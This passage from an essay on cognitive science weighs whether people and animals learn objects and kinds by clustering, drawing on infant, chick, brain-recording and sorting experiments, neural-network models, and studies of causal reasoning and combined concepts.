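When the rod stayed still behind the block, the preference disappeared. Looking time rose by 4.6 seconds for the broken rod and 3.5 for the complete one. Under the Gestalt theory, infants should still have seen one connected rod, because the ends matched in color and lined up. In a later experiment, researchers replaced the bottom of the rod with a polygon that neither matched the top nor lined up with it. When the two pieces moved together, infants again looked longer at the version with a gap (an increase of 19.6 seconds, against 5.4 for the version without one). College students who rated the same displays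 had a strong impression that the stationary rod was connected and a weaker impression that the mismatched pieces were, so adults do use appearance. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* extends the result to rods that move up and down or toward and away from the infant.

A clustering method could reproduce these results if it compared surfaces only by velocity. It would group the two ends of the rod together because they have the same velocity, while the block is still. But it would have to give all the weight to motion and none to color, and the last section explained why such weights do not come from the items themselves. Kellman and Spelke propose that the weights come from the infant's unlearned conception of an object.

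The rod experiments do not show whether infants learn this principle or are born with it. Four-month-olds cannot yet reach for and grasp things or search behind obstacles, so they probably did not learn about objects in the way Piaget proposed, by handling them, but they could have learned by watching. Later experiments found that newborns respond to the moving rod as if it were two separate pieces. We would expect this if infants learn the principle in their first months, but newborns might instead have the principle and be unable to see the motion well enough to apply it.

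### Counting ducks and balls

Xu and Carey tested whether infants can use continuity, and also kind, to work out how many objects there are. In their first experiment, 12 ten-month-olds faced two screens with a gap between them. A toy duck came out from behind the left screen and went back. About two seconds later, an identical duck did the same from behind the right screen. Nothing crossed the gap. The infants also saw the same event with two identical balls. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked longer at one toy (9.3 seconds) than at two (7.5 seconds), so they seem to have expected two. They had shown no such preference before seeing the toys move.

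The second experiment used a single wide screen, with a duck coming out on the left and a ball on the right. An adult would infer two toys. The 16 infants looked for 7.3 seconds at one toy and 10.3 at two. Infants who had not seen any toys come out showed almost the same preference for two (8.3 and 11.7 seconds), so seeing the duck and the ball come out separately made no detectable difference. A third group first saw both toys at once, one on each side of the screen. These infants then looked equally long at one toy and at two, which suggests that one toy now surprised them enough to cancel the usual preference.

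The infants could tell a duck from a ball. In a third experiment, they grew bored when shown one duck after another but not when a duck and a ball alternated. Using familiar objects such as bottles and cups did not help ten-month-olds, but twelve-month-olds succeeded with them. Only 4 of the 16 twelve-month-olds looked longer at two objects than at one, compared with 13 of 16 ten-month-olds in the same test.

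Together, the first two experiments provide a good test of whether infants follow objects by clustering glimpses. The wide screen was as wide as the two narrow screens and the gap combined, and the toys came out on the same schedule. The two ducks were therefore as far apart in space and time as the duck and the ball, and they looked much more alike. A method that joins the closest glimpses would join the two ducks first. Ten-month-olds instead treated the identical ducks as two objects, but gave no sign of treating the duck and the ball as two. The decisive evidence was the empty gap, which a single duck would have had to cross in plain view. To use that evidence, a learner needs some model of what it would have seen if there had been only one duck. Continuity provides such a model, whether infants are born with it or learn it.

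Motion also helps infants separate objects that touch. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* reports that ten-month-olds who saw a cup on top of a shoe treated them as two objects only if they had seen one move relative to the other. Twelve-month-olds needed only to see what the objects were.

It is less clear what changes between ten and twelve months. The older infants may have acquired kinds such as "ball" and "bottle", or they may just make better use of differences in shape. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) cite findings that twelve-month-olds use a difference in shape between two kinds of object but ignore a similar difference between two cups. This supports the first explanation, but, as they point out, objects of different kinds usually differ in more ways than two cups do. Lin et al. (2024) describe how infants notice if a large ball turns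 into a small one behind a screen too narrow to hide both, yet infants who notice a change in a feature may still fail to use that feature to tell objects apart and count them.

### Parts that appear together

Lengyel, Žalalytė and colleagues (2019), in *Unimodal statistical learning produces multimodal object-like representations*, proposed that an object is whatever has consistent statistics, and that people can find it by noticing which parts keep appearing together. In their view, edges and boundaries are only one example of such statistics.

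In one experiment, researchers invented 12 abstract shapes and secretly grouped them into six pairs. Adult participants then saw 444 scenes for 0.7 seconds each. Every scene contained three of the pairs packed into a single block, with no lines or colors to show where one pair ended and another began. The only clue to the pairs was how consistently shapes appeared together. Whenever a shape appeared, its partner appeared beside it in the same arrangement, while any other shape appeared in fewer than half of those scenes. Afterward, participants picked the true pair over a false one 77% of the time.

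The experimenters also tested whether participants had learned to treat the pairs as objects by having them pull scenes apart with two robotic handles. Participants had already practiced on colored rectangles, where breaking a rectangle took more force than pulling two rectangles apart. They then saw four of the abstract shapes arranged in a square and had to pull just hard enough to separate it. Virtual clamps held the square together, so participants never found out whether they had used the right force. They tended to pull harder when the pull would have broken pairs in half. The effect was weak, with an average correlation of 0.27 between their force and the correct one, but participants who recognized the pairs well by sight also pulled more accurately.

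A second group learned by touch. Some of their pairs were hard to break and others broke easily, but both types appeared equally often on screen. Participants later judged the hard-to-break pairs more familiar 60% of the time, though the statistical evidence was weak.

These experiments count as clustering. The items are shapes, the features are the scenes they appear in or the force that separates them, and each cluster is a pair. Lengyel and colleagues conclude that cohesion and the other infant criteria may be sufficient but not necessary for seeing an object. They acknowledge that a statistical unit may have to meet further criteria, such as cohesion, before it becomes a real mental object. All the participants were adults who already knew a great deal about objects. Infants are sensitive to similar statistics, but the researchers did not test whether infants use these statistics to form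 their first idea of an object.

The method also has limits. In a garden, a flower appears with its pot as reliably as with its stem, until someone repots it. The participants learned a recurring pattern, that one shape goes with another, but they couldn't know whether a pair in the tenth scene was the same individual as an identical pair in the fiftieth. Co-occurrence can therefore help a learner separate a flower from its surroundings, but not identify which of two identical flowers it is looking at.

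### Views that follow one another

The front and back of a flower never appear in the same glimpse, so a learner cannot join them by noticing which parts appear together. But when someone walks around the flower, the two views follow each other within seconds. A learner could use this by looking for properties that change slowly. One way to do so is to compute a number y(t) from the image at each time t, and to choose the calculation that makes the average of

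(y(t+1) − y(t))²

as small as possible. The learner also has to keep the average of y at 0 and its variance at 1, since otherwise it could output the same number for every image and achieve a perfect but useless score.

Suppose a baby sees the front, side, front and side of a cup, then the same sequence for a shoe, and each view is assigned a number y. If y is 1 for fronts and −1 for sides, it changes by 2 at every step, so the average squared change is 4. If y is 1 for the cup and −1 for the shoe, it changes only once in seven steps, so the average is 4/7, or about 0.57. The number that changes more slowly identifies the object regardless of the angle, even if the fronts of the cup and shoe look more alike than the cup's front and side.

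Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, tested whether the brain learns in a similar way. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the visual system where many neurons respond to particular objects despite changes in position, size and pose. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, which models the result, describes the experiment. An object appeared above or below the point where a monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes to it. At one location, the experimenters always swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement, while at the other they left it unchanged.

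If the brain treats successive views as views of one thing, it should begin to confuse the two objects, but only where they were swapped. Li and DiCarlo found that neurons changed in this way. A neuron that at first responded more to one object lost some of that preference at the swapped location, and could even reverse it. The effect grew with experience and was significant in single neurons after an hour.

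A change in an animal's neurons does not by itself show that its recognition has changed. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) modeled how the neurons change and used the model to predict how people's recognition shifts after similar visual experience. There is also evidence that the way children look at things suits this kind of learning. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, computer models that learned from successive images recognized objects better when the images followed toddlers' real eye movements than when they followed random ones.

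This could be called clustering by closeness in time rather than by appearance, since the swapped objects looked no more alike at the end of the experiment than at the start. It also makes learned knowledge harder to separate from built-in knowledge. A brain that links successive views learns which views belong to a cup, but its learning rule already assumes that successive views usually show the same thing. This assumption is a weak version of continuity, and the learner needs it before it can learn anything by this method.

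Slowness can join two different views of one daisy, but it cannot separate two daisies that look exactly alike. Identical images always give the same value of y, so the learner also has to keep track of where each flower is.

### Chicks raised with one object

Experimenters can control almost everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with a human baby. Chicks can walk on their first day and do not need their parents, so an experimenter can hatch them in the dark and move them straight into a chamber containing only food, water and two screens. The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues raise chicks this way, showing them virtual objects on the screens. They feed the chicks grain because a heap of grain does not keep its shape as a solid object does.

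*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states that chicks that have seen only a single object can separate an object from its background, recognize it from new angles and keep track of it when it is hidden. These abilities can't have come from comparing many objects, but the chicks had seen many views of the one object and could still have learned by linking those views.

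Chicks need surprisingly little experience to learn to recognize an object. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, the object appeared in just three images, each rotated 15 degrees from the next, with no smooth motion between them. Many of the chicks still learned to recognize it from other angles. This counts against the idea that recognition depends on gradual change, though the three images did follow one another in time. Whether slow motion has a special role is also in dispute. Another group reported that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects, but when Lemaire (2020) tried to repeat the result in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, the chicks preferred fast ones.

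Some kinds of experience seem necessary for recognizing objects. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks learned to recognize virtual objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. The learner also matters. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained artificial agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers. The agents tended to recognize an object only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks could recognize it from new ones. The input was matched, so the chicks must have contributed something those agents lacked.

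The best evidence for a built-in principle comes from studies of hidden objects. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes two experiments with 16 chicks, which continued to expect hidden objects to persist even when their visual experience contradicted this. An animal that learned only from the statistics of its surroundings should have learned that hidden objects don't persist. The result shows that a brain can have this expectation without learning it from what it sees, but not that the human brain does. A bird that walks on its first day may well need more built-in knowledge than a baby who can't walk for a year.

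### The same cup at every meal

Human infants see many more objects than these chicks, but they see a few of them far more often than the rest. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of the objects her one-year-old son saw and the names he heard for them. Most of his experience of "ducks" came from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck candy dispenser, and she worried that he could not learn the category from so few examples.

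Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found that his experience was typical. They used recordings from head cameras worn by 14 infants, aged 7 to 11 months, during 87 mealtimes. They sampled one image every five seconds and had people identify each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. On average, the most common object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the three most common for 78%. The share of the most common object ranged from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables.

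The same cup might appear upright, upside down, in the dishwasher or mostly hidden, and two views of it could differ more than views of two different cups. To study this variation, the researchers linked the images with the most similar colors within each category. They found dense clusters of similar images with sparser links between them, a pattern they call "lumpy". These clusters do not neatly match individual objects, since the same cup contributed both very similar and very dissimilar images. The measure covered the whole image, so some of the similarity may have come from the kitchen.

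Ramirez and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps infants generalize. An infant who has learned how her own cup's appearance varies may already know something about how other cups vary in appearance. She would then need to see only a few other cups to connect them with her own. If so, knowledge of individual objects contributes to knowledge of kinds, and a learner that treated every image as a separate example would miss some of the information in repeated views of the same object.

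Ramirez and colleagues tested whether the idea is plausible by training three image-recognition models on small sets of pictures. Some sets contained many views of a few individuals and fewer views of the others, while the rest drew evenly on all the individuals. Training on the uneven sets made the models slightly better at classifying individuals that were not in their training sets, with every model and both collections of pictures. This gives some support to the idea that uneven experience helps, but not specifically to the idea that following individuals through time does, because the models learned from category labels that didn't identify which pictures showed the same individual. The researchers have not yet tested the hypothesis on infants, which would require controlling which objects infants see and then checking whether they recognize new ones.

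## Do people learn kinds by clustering?

Learning a kind such as "flower" by clustering means grouping different flowers without being told they belong together. Young babies are useful for testing whether people do this, because they know no names and almost nothing about how animals live or what objects are for.

### Cats and dogs at three months

Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, showed three- and four-month-old babies color photographs of either cats or dogs. Each baby saw 12 different animals, two at a time, for a minute and a half in total. The baby then saw a new cat next to a new dog. A baby who had formed a category of cats should treat the new cat as familiar and look longer at the dog. All the animals were about the same size in the photographs, so the babies could not use size to tell cats from dogs.

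The 12 babies who had seen cats spent 65% of their looking time on the dog. The 12 who had seen dogs spent 50% of theirs on the cat, as we would expect if they did not distinguish the two. The babies seemed to form a category of cats that excluded dogs, but a category of dogs that included cats. Control groups ruled out some simpler explanations, because babies who had seen neither kind beforehand did not prefer dogs to cats, and babies could tell individual cats apart and individual dogs apart. However, looking times varied so much among the babies who had seen dogs that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

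Quinn and colleagues suspected that the dogs had been too varied. Mothers rated how typical each animal was, and their ratings covered a wider range for the dogs than for the cats. When two more groups of babies saw a less varied set of dogs, they looked at the new cat 63% and 65% of the time, so their category of dogs now excluded cats.

French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) gave a more exact explanation in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*. They measured ten features of each photographed animal, such as leg length, nose width and the distance between the eyes. In the original photographs, most of the cats' measurements fell within the range of the dogs', but most of the dogs' fell outside the range of the cats'. Suppose the dogs' noses are 2 to 10 units wide and the cats' are 3 to 5. A nose 4 units wide will be familiar to a baby who has just seen the dogs,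 but a nose 8 units wide will be new to a baby who has just seen the cats.

French and colleagues built this idea into a small neural network that takes in the ten measurements, passes them through eight internal units and tries to reproduce them. A large error means that the animal is unlike those the network trained on, and they treated it as the equivalent of a long look. The model predicted that different photographs could reverse the babies' behavior, so they chose dogs that looked much alike and cats of very different breeds. Babies who saw these dogs then looked at the new cat 73% of the time, while babies who saw these cats looked at the new dog 56% of the time, which was not reliably more than half. This time the difference between the groups was significant.

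In both sets of photographs, the category with the wider range was also more varied. A third set separated the two properties. The dogs were still more varied than the cats, but the two ranges barely overlapped. Each category now excluded the other (61% after cats and 63% after dogs), so the overlap mattered and a difference in variety was not enough.

Ten adults sorted the photographs from the second and third sets without being told what the categories were. In each set, nine made no mistakes and one made a single mistake. The babies' categories changed with the animals they had just seen, while the adults' did not. Adults have a lot of experience with cats, so this difference doesn't show that they acquired the category in some other way. It does mean that a baby's category of cats in these experiments is much more temporary than an adult's.

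The results are good evidence that babies keep track of the range of features in what they see. They are weaker evidence of clustering, because each baby saw only one kind of animal before the test, so the experimenters had already done the grouping. Quinn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tests clustering more directly, though with dot patterns, which are much simpler than cats. Babies of the same age saw square-like and triangle-like patterns in a single sequence, so they had to sort the patterns themselves, and they formed a separate category for each shape.

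Babies also seem to favor some features over others. In Quinn and Eimas (1996), *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, information from the head and face was necessary and sufficient for infants to form a category of cats that excluded dogs. French and colleagues chose their ten measurements with such findings in mind, so the network started with features that suited the task. Mermillod et al. (2013) argue that the network fits older infants better than three- and four-month-olds, so it may also be the wrong model for this age. The network correctly predicted which photographs would change the babies' behavior, but these predictions depend mainly on the overlap of the features, and another learning method might make them too.

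### Categories in the brain at two months

Looking times show whether babies distinguish two things, but they are weak evidence of how the brain represents them. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned the brains of awake babies while they looked at pictures. The final data came from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. The study used three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts.

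The researchers compared the patterns of activity that the pictures produced in ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognize things. Even in two-month-olds, pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns than pictures from different categories, including after the researchers controlled for similarities in size, elongation, color and compactness. The patterns also separated living from nonliving things. Their correlation with this division, adjusted for the same four properties, was about 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

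In all three age groups, the rubber duck was grouped with the living things. Adults know that a rubber duck is not alive, so they must have some knowledge of kinds that does not come from this grouping. The concept could still start with visual similarity.

It is unclear whether two-month-olds learned these categories. O'Doherty and colleagues found that a neural network trained on images matched the babies' brain patterns better than an untrained one, and that a network trained without labels also matched them well. This shows that a learner could acquire similar features from images alone. But two-month-olds have seen little and their eyesight is poor, so the researchers also consider that a biological mechanism may prepare this region to distinguish categories from birth. Other pictures might also show weaker categories, because the researchers selected these partly for the strong, easily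 separated responses they produced in adults.

### What one child saw

Researchers can also test whether categories can come from experience by training a machine on some of what a child sees and hears. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network called CVCL on video from a camera one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The data consisted of about 600,000 frames and 37,500 things people said to the child. The network learned to match each frame with the words spoken at that moment rather than with words from other moments, and it could then pick out objects by name.

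In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network had also learned to recognize objects whose names never appeared in its training. They looked for individual units that responded to a particular kind of object, such as a rug. They then showed the network four pictures, one of a rug, and counted its answer as correct if the "rug" unit responded most strongly to the rug.

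Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network was right 80% of the time for objects whose names it had encountered and 77% of the time for the rest. Another network, trained on the same child's video without words, scored 78% on both groups. This level of performance therefore didn't require words, which supports the view that a child could have visual categories before learning their names.

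The test is easier than it sounds, though. The researchers found suitable units for just under half of the 200 kinds of object in their picture collection. When they replaced most of the network's visual settings with random ones, they still found units for about 28%. They also identified the units partly with pictures from the collection used in the test, so some of the 77% may reflect units that happened to suit those pictures. The names came from a much larger model trained on captioned images from the internet. Human categories could have entered through the tool that found them, as Byrnes suspected of Wentworth's method.

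Even a perfect score would not show that the network had grouped rugs together, because its rug unit only has to respond more to a rug than to three other things. A unit that detected flat, patterned surfaces would often pass, though it would also respond to curtains and tablecloths. Ke and colleagues have shown that one child's view of the world contains enough information to learn useful features, but a learner with those features still has to draw the boundaries between kinds.

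### Sorting by one feature

Experimenters can ask adults to divide a set of unfamiliar things into groups, without giving them feedback on their choices. *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987) reports seven experiments that used this kind of task to see when people group things by family resemblance.

Suppose ten cartoon animals differ in head shape, body markings, tail length and number of legs. Each feature has two versions, written as 1 and 0. Five of the animals are 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The other five are their opposites: 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. A person sorting by family resemblance would keep each set of five together, since each animal shares at least three features with the most typical member of its set. A person sorting only by head shape, the first digit, would swap 0111 and 1000 between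 the sets.

People in such experiments overwhelmingly sorted by one feature, even when the experimenters tried to discourage it. They were more willing to use several features when the features were correlated, especially when they could see how one might cause another. The preference for a single feature is hard to explain if people always form new categories by grouping things by overall similarity.

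People may start with a single feature even when some of their finished groups look like they are based on family resemblance. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) proposes that a person first looks for a defining feature and uses it to create the initial groups, then adds any leftover items to the group they most resemble. For example, if some animals have round heads, some have square heads and a few have triangular heads, a person might make one group of round-headed animals and one of square-headed animals, then place the triangular-headed ones by their other features. The finished groups would have no single defining feature.

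But sorting by one feature may be a reasonable way to cluster these particular animals. Before sorting, describing an animal takes 4 bits, because each of its four features is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Within each family-resemblance group, four animals out of five share the usual version of each feature, so describing an animal takes about 2.89 bits once its group is known. If the groups are based on the first feature, that feature takes no bits. Each of the other three has its usual version in three animals out of five, so the description takes about 2.91 bits. By this measure, the two ways of sorting are almost equally good.

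Grouping animals by family resemblance works better than grouping them by the first feature if the aim is to guess as many features as possible. Someone who knows an animal's family-resemblance group can expect to guess 3.2 of its four features correctly, compared with 2.8 for first-feature groups. The prediction that people who cluster will sort by family resemblance therefore depends on what the clusters are for.

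The number of features matters more. Suppose the animals had 20 features, each matching the group's usual version 80% of the time and independent of the others within a group. The family-resemblance groups would then save about 5.6 bits per animal, while groups based on a single feature would save only about 2.8. Real flowers and cats have far more than four features, so people might use a simple rule for cartoons in a laboratory and still learn about flowers by combining many features. This makes the results weaker evidence about natural kinds, but it doesn't explain them away, because people sorted by one feature with several kinds of materials.

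### What people draw

*Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) tests a different prediction, that pictures of one kind of thing should resemble one another more than they resemble pictures of other things. The study analyzed 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts from an online game in which players had 20 seconds to draw something, such as a fish, while a computer tried to guess what it was. The researchers used a neural network to turn each drawing into a point in a space of visual features, then looked for dense groups of points within each concept.

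Drawings of donuts formed one cluster. Fish formed two, one facing left and one facing right, and pizza formed two, a whole pie and a slice. The median was two clusters per concept, but watermelon formed nine and crow formed 21.

The cluster most similar to any given cluster belonged to the same concept only 6.3% of the time. A slice of pizza was most similar to a triangle, and the whole pizza ranked 284th among all the concepts in similarity to the slice. A learner that grouped these drawings by visual similarity would put pizza slices with triangles and would have no reason to connect them to whole pizzas.

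This is strong evidence that a kind need not be a single cluster of outlines. It is weaker evidence against clustering with richer data, because a 20-second sketch leaves out color, texture, taste and most of the surroundings. A child also sees people cut a pie into slices. A learner that linked images that follow one another, as monkeys' brains learn to do in the studies from the last section, could connect the pie with the slice even though they look different.

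Some concepts formed much tighter clusters than others, measured by the share of drawings that fell into a clear cluster rather than being scattered between clusters. Concepts that people experience mainly through touch, or with their hands and arms, tended to form clearer clusters. Most of the other properties tested, which included how concrete a concept is, showed no significant relationship. The tendency has clear exceptions. People handle both clarinets and wine bottles, but only 14% of the clarinet drawings counted as scattered, compared with 98% of the wine bottle drawings. For concepts whose drawings were mostly scattered, the researchers used another method that looks for dense patches, so the number of clusters depends partly on the method.

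Handling an object may give people a clearer idea of its shape, or the objects we hold may simply have fewer parts or a more obvious angle from which to draw them. The drawings aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They also overrepresent the recognizable forms of each concept, because the researchers only had drawings that the computer had guessed correctly.

Players in different countries favored different forms. When Pera and colleagues grouped countries by the forms their players drew, the groups were largely regional, such as South America, Europe and the English-speaking countries. The researchers then compared the similarities between countries' drawings with an index of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values and beliefs. Similarities between drawings matched the index 32% better than similarities between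 words did.

That figure comes from the analysis of the 100 countries with the most drawings, about half of which had matching survey data. With the top 25 or 50 countries, the advantage was only 3% or 4%. The comparison also put words at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave each country the word similarities of its main language. The United States and Australia therefore had identical word similarities, while their drawings could differ.

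These results show that culture affects which example of a thing people think of, or at least which one they draw, but not that people disagree about what belongs to the category. Someone who draws a slice when asked for a pizza will still recognize a whole one, and someone who draws a smartphone usually knows that a landline is a phone.

### Names and similarities

People can see the same similarities among objects but group them differently by name. In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues showed photographs of 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups of speakers largely agreed when they sorted the containers by similarity, but their names for the containers formed quite different groups.

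People with different languages arrived at much the same groups, which supports clustering as an account of similarity. But they didn't put the same things under one name, as they would if a word simply labeled a cluster the speaker had already found. Languages also have histories, and a name can spread from one container to another because of what it holds, who sells it or what people called an older version.

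It also limits the argument from *Natural Latents* that babies can learn words from a few examples because they already have the candidate meanings. A few examples could be enough for a word whose meaning matches a cluster. Learning the name of a container could take many more, because a child may have to learn which clusters share a name in the local language and which are divided between names. Containers may be especially hard because manufacturers can make a bottle in almost any shape, which fills in the gaps between clusters, while no similar range of forms exists between a rose and a pine tree.

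### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

Something can look like one kind of thing and be another. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk, and asked them what the animal was now. The youngest children mostly said it was a skunk, but older children mostly said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, even the older children accepted that it was now a feeder.

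Clustering by appearance explains the answers of the youngest children but not those of the older ones. If the older children had clustered by appearance, they would have called the altered animal a skunk, because it looks and smells like one. They also used origin to decide what the animal was, but not what the coffeepot was. This fits a distinction that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to Aristotle, in which animals and plants have essences that make them what they are, while an artifact such as a bed is defined by its intended function.

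The change with age has more than one possible explanation. Children may first learn clusters of visible features and later come to believe that something inside an animal determines its kind. Or even the youngest children may already expect this, but not know enough about animals to realize that an operation leaves what is inside unchanged. In either case, older children's judgments about raccoons depend on something they cannot see.

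### Causes and functions

In a 1985 paper, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had already proposed an account that would explain this. They argued that knowledge of how features are connected makes a concept coherent, and that similarity cannot, since it depends on which features are chosen. For example, a bird's wings, feathers and light bones belong together because they help it fly. A list of these features without the connections would leave out much of what people know about birds.

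One of their examples is a man who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. An observer may conclude that he is drunk, because drunkenness would explain the behavior. People wouldn't list jumping into pools fully dressed as a typical feature of drunk people, and most drunk people never do it.

Philosophers and psychologists call the wider view the theory-theory because it compares concepts to parts of a scientific theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* contrasts it with the view that people acquire prototypes by a simple statistical process and then passively adjust them to new examples. According to the theory-theory, people use concepts to explain things and may revise several related concepts together when an explanation changes.

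This account fits the evidence from older children and adults better than clustering by appearance does. It explains why the raccoon remains a raccoon, and why people in sorting experiments used more features when they could see a causal connection between them. It also gives a reason to weight some features more than others. The shape of a coffeepot's spout matters because it affects how the coffee pours, while the color usually doesn't affect what the pot can do.

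The theory-based account is much less convincing as an explanation of where concepts begin. A theory is made of concepts, so no one can use a theory to form their first concepts. The three-month-olds in Quinn and colleagues' experiments presumably had no theory of what makes a cat a cat, yet they treated a new cat as familiar after seeing 12 others. French and colleagues suggest that infants start with perceptual categories and later enrich them with information that is not obvious from appearance. This seems the most plausible way to combine the two accounts, though infants could also start with some expectations about causes, just as Spelke argues they start with some about objects.

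### Can clustering discover causes?

A defender of clustering can reply that causes are just latent variables, like the kind of flower in the mixture model of the garden. A richer model could infer that animals have hidden natures, which cause their appearance and which they pass on to their young. The older children would then be clustering too, with better features.

Suppose a learner starts out thinking an animal is equally likely to be a raccoon or a skunk. It then finds that the animal has a white stripe and a strong smell, each of which favors skunk by 50 to 1, and that its parents were raccoons, which favors raccoon by 1,000 to 1. A simple mixture model treats the stripe and the smell as independent once the kind is known, so it multiplies their odds to get 2,500 to 1 in favor of skunk. The evidence about the parents reduces this to 2.5 to 1, still in favor of skunk.

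That answer is wrong because the operation caused both the stripe and the smell. In a model that includes the operation, these features favor neither kind, since the doctors would have produced them whatever the animal was. Only the parents provide evidence, and the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of raccoon. The older children also answered that the animal was a raccoon.

So the reply works for the raccoon, and it supports Wentworth against Byrnes. Wentworth's claim that clustering leads to hidden structure depended on clustering being "roughly-Bayesian", and Keil's older children do seem to reason about a hidden cause instead of the distance between appearances. But the calculation only worked because the model already included the fact that an operation can change a stripe without changing the animal's kind. A learner that had to discover this would need suitable evidence, such as seeing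 that a raccoon with dyed fur still has raccoon babies. Most children have never seen anything like that. They may have learned it from what adults say about animals, in which case the kind does not come only from patterns in their own sensory data.

The bird feeder needs a different model, in which changing an object's form and use can change what it is. A learner could in principle discover this difference too. An animal's parentage predicts its diet, insides and offspring, while a bird feeder's past as a coffeepot predicts little of interest about it. A clustering account that derived both answers from such evidence would be impressive.

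The reply becomes empty if its defenders choose the hidden variables only after seeing the children's answers. They could explain the raccoon with a variable for origin and the bird feeder with one for function. If the children had given the opposite answers, the defenders could have swapped the variables. "People cluster" would then mean only that people's judgments depend on something.

To avoid this, a clustering account has to specify in advance what data the learner receives, which kinds of hidden variable it can consider, and how it chooses among them. The account can then make predictions that could prove false. For example, we could show a learner many ordinary animals with their parents and offspring, then test whether it relies on parentage when it first meets a disguised animal. If it relied on appearance instead, the account would fail for that learner. If we had to tell it that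 parentage matters, it might reach the right answer, but clustering would not have discovered the kind.

Even a successful account of the raccoon would not explain how the observer knew that the man in the pool was drunk. A model that stores how often each feature occurs among drunk people provides no useful information about a feature it has never recorded. The observer can explain a case she has never seen by combining things she already knows, such as that alcohol impairs judgment and that a person with impaired judgment might do something foolish near a pool.

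## Concepts made by combining known ones

Combining known concepts is a different process from clustering, because someone can form the concept of a rubber wine glass before anyone has seen one, when there are no items to group. Byrnes, who gave this example, allowed for combined concepts as a footnote to clustering.

Combined concepts are common. A language with 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns has ten million possible pairs, and hearing them all at one a minute, 16 hours a day, would take more than 28 years. In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) point out that we cannot have learned what is typical of each combination from examples, because many combinations are new to us.

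People can predict, before seeing a rubber wine glass, that it won't shatter when it falls. They couldn't get this prediction from the wine glass cluster, because almost everything in it shatters. A defender of clustering could reply that the rubber glass would join the cluster because it has the right shape. That may be how people recognize it as a wine glass, but it doesn't explain how they predict that it won't shatter.

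### Which parent wins

The combined concept has two parents, "rubber" and "wine glass", and it takes some features from each:

| Feature | Rubber things | Wine glasses | Rubber wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shape | Varies | Bowl, stem and foot | Bowl, stem and foot |
| Use | Varies | Drinking wine | Drinking wine |
| Stiffness | Flexible | Rigid | Flexible |
| When dropped | Bounces | Shatters | Bounces |
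| Transparency | Usually opaque | Clear | Probably opaque |

The parents agree that water doesn't get through. Rubber things have no usual shape or use, so these come from the wine glass. On the last three features the parents conflict, and rubber wins each time. It would not win on everything, though. If most of the rubber objects someone had seen were tires, they still wouldn't expect a rubber wine glass to have a hole in the middle. (The predictions can also be wrong. Shops sell flexible wine glasses in clear silicone.)

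Intersecting the parent concepts does not produce the last column. Their clusters have no overlap because the learner has seen no item that belongs to both. Keeping only the features the parents share leaves little more than "waterproof", which also describes a bucket. Keeping all the features of both gives an object that is both rigid and flexible.

Averaging the two cluster centers is no better. Suppose a learner rates stiffness from 0 to 10, and rubber things average 2 while wine glasses average 10. The midpoint is 6, which might be right for a plastic cup but is too stiff for a rubber wine glass. Averaging the shape of a wine glass with the shapes of tires, gloves and erasers doesn't produce the shape of any real object. Averaging also ignores word order, so it gives the same result for "dog house", which is a kind of house, and "house dog", which is a kind of dog.

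### The pet fish

In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made a similar objection to the theory that concepts are prototypes, meaning summaries of what is typical of a kind. They considered a rule from fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which an item gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much it belongs to a category. Under this rule, an item's score for a combined category is the lower of its scores for the two original categories. A guppy seems to be a poor example of a pet (compared with a dog) and of a fish (compared with a trout), but an excellent example of a pet fish. Yet if it scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule gives it only 0.4 as a pet fish.

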